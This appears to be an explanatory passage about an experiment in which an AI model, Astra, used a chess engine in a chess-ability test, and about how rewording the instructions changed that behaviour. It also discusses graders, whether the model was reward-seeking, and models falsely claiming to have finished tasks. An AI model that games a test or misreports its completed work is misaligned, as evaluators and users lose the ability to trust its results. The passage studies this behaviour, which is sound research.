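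Hoang also looked for the smallest change that would work. This involved trying 41 versions of the instructions three times each, then retesting the five most promising in ten new games, which protects the results from the winner's curse. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. With a linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge", the model used the engine in three of ten.

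If the original instructions allowed tools, a grader that counts engine use as cheating makes the same error in all 20 games. Hoang concludes that evaluators should separate a model's failure to infer an unstated rule from its decision to break one it understood. *why do models task game* raises a similar question about models' false claims to have finished a task, which may be misguided attempts to do what the user wanted.

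A reader of Hoang's post objected that precise wording is a poor remedy. An experimenter can try 41 versions and keep the one that works, but a user needs the model to do the intended thing the first time. On this view, using the engine was a failure even if the model misunderstood the instructions, because a test of chess ability plainly implies that the player chooses the moves. By this standard, the model must do what the user evidently meant and not just obey the stated rules, so all 20 games count as failures.

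The chess results don't settle whether Astra was reward-seeking. With the words "your own reasoning" added, the instructions still gave a point only for a win, yet the model gave up the engine in nine games and lost all nine. Evidently, it was not willing to do anything to raise the stated score. But the new wording may also have changed what it believed the evaluator would penalize, in which case it could have been seeking approval under both versions. An experiment to separate these explanations would need to keep the instructions fixed and change only the model's beliefs about the grader, as the contrastive documents do.
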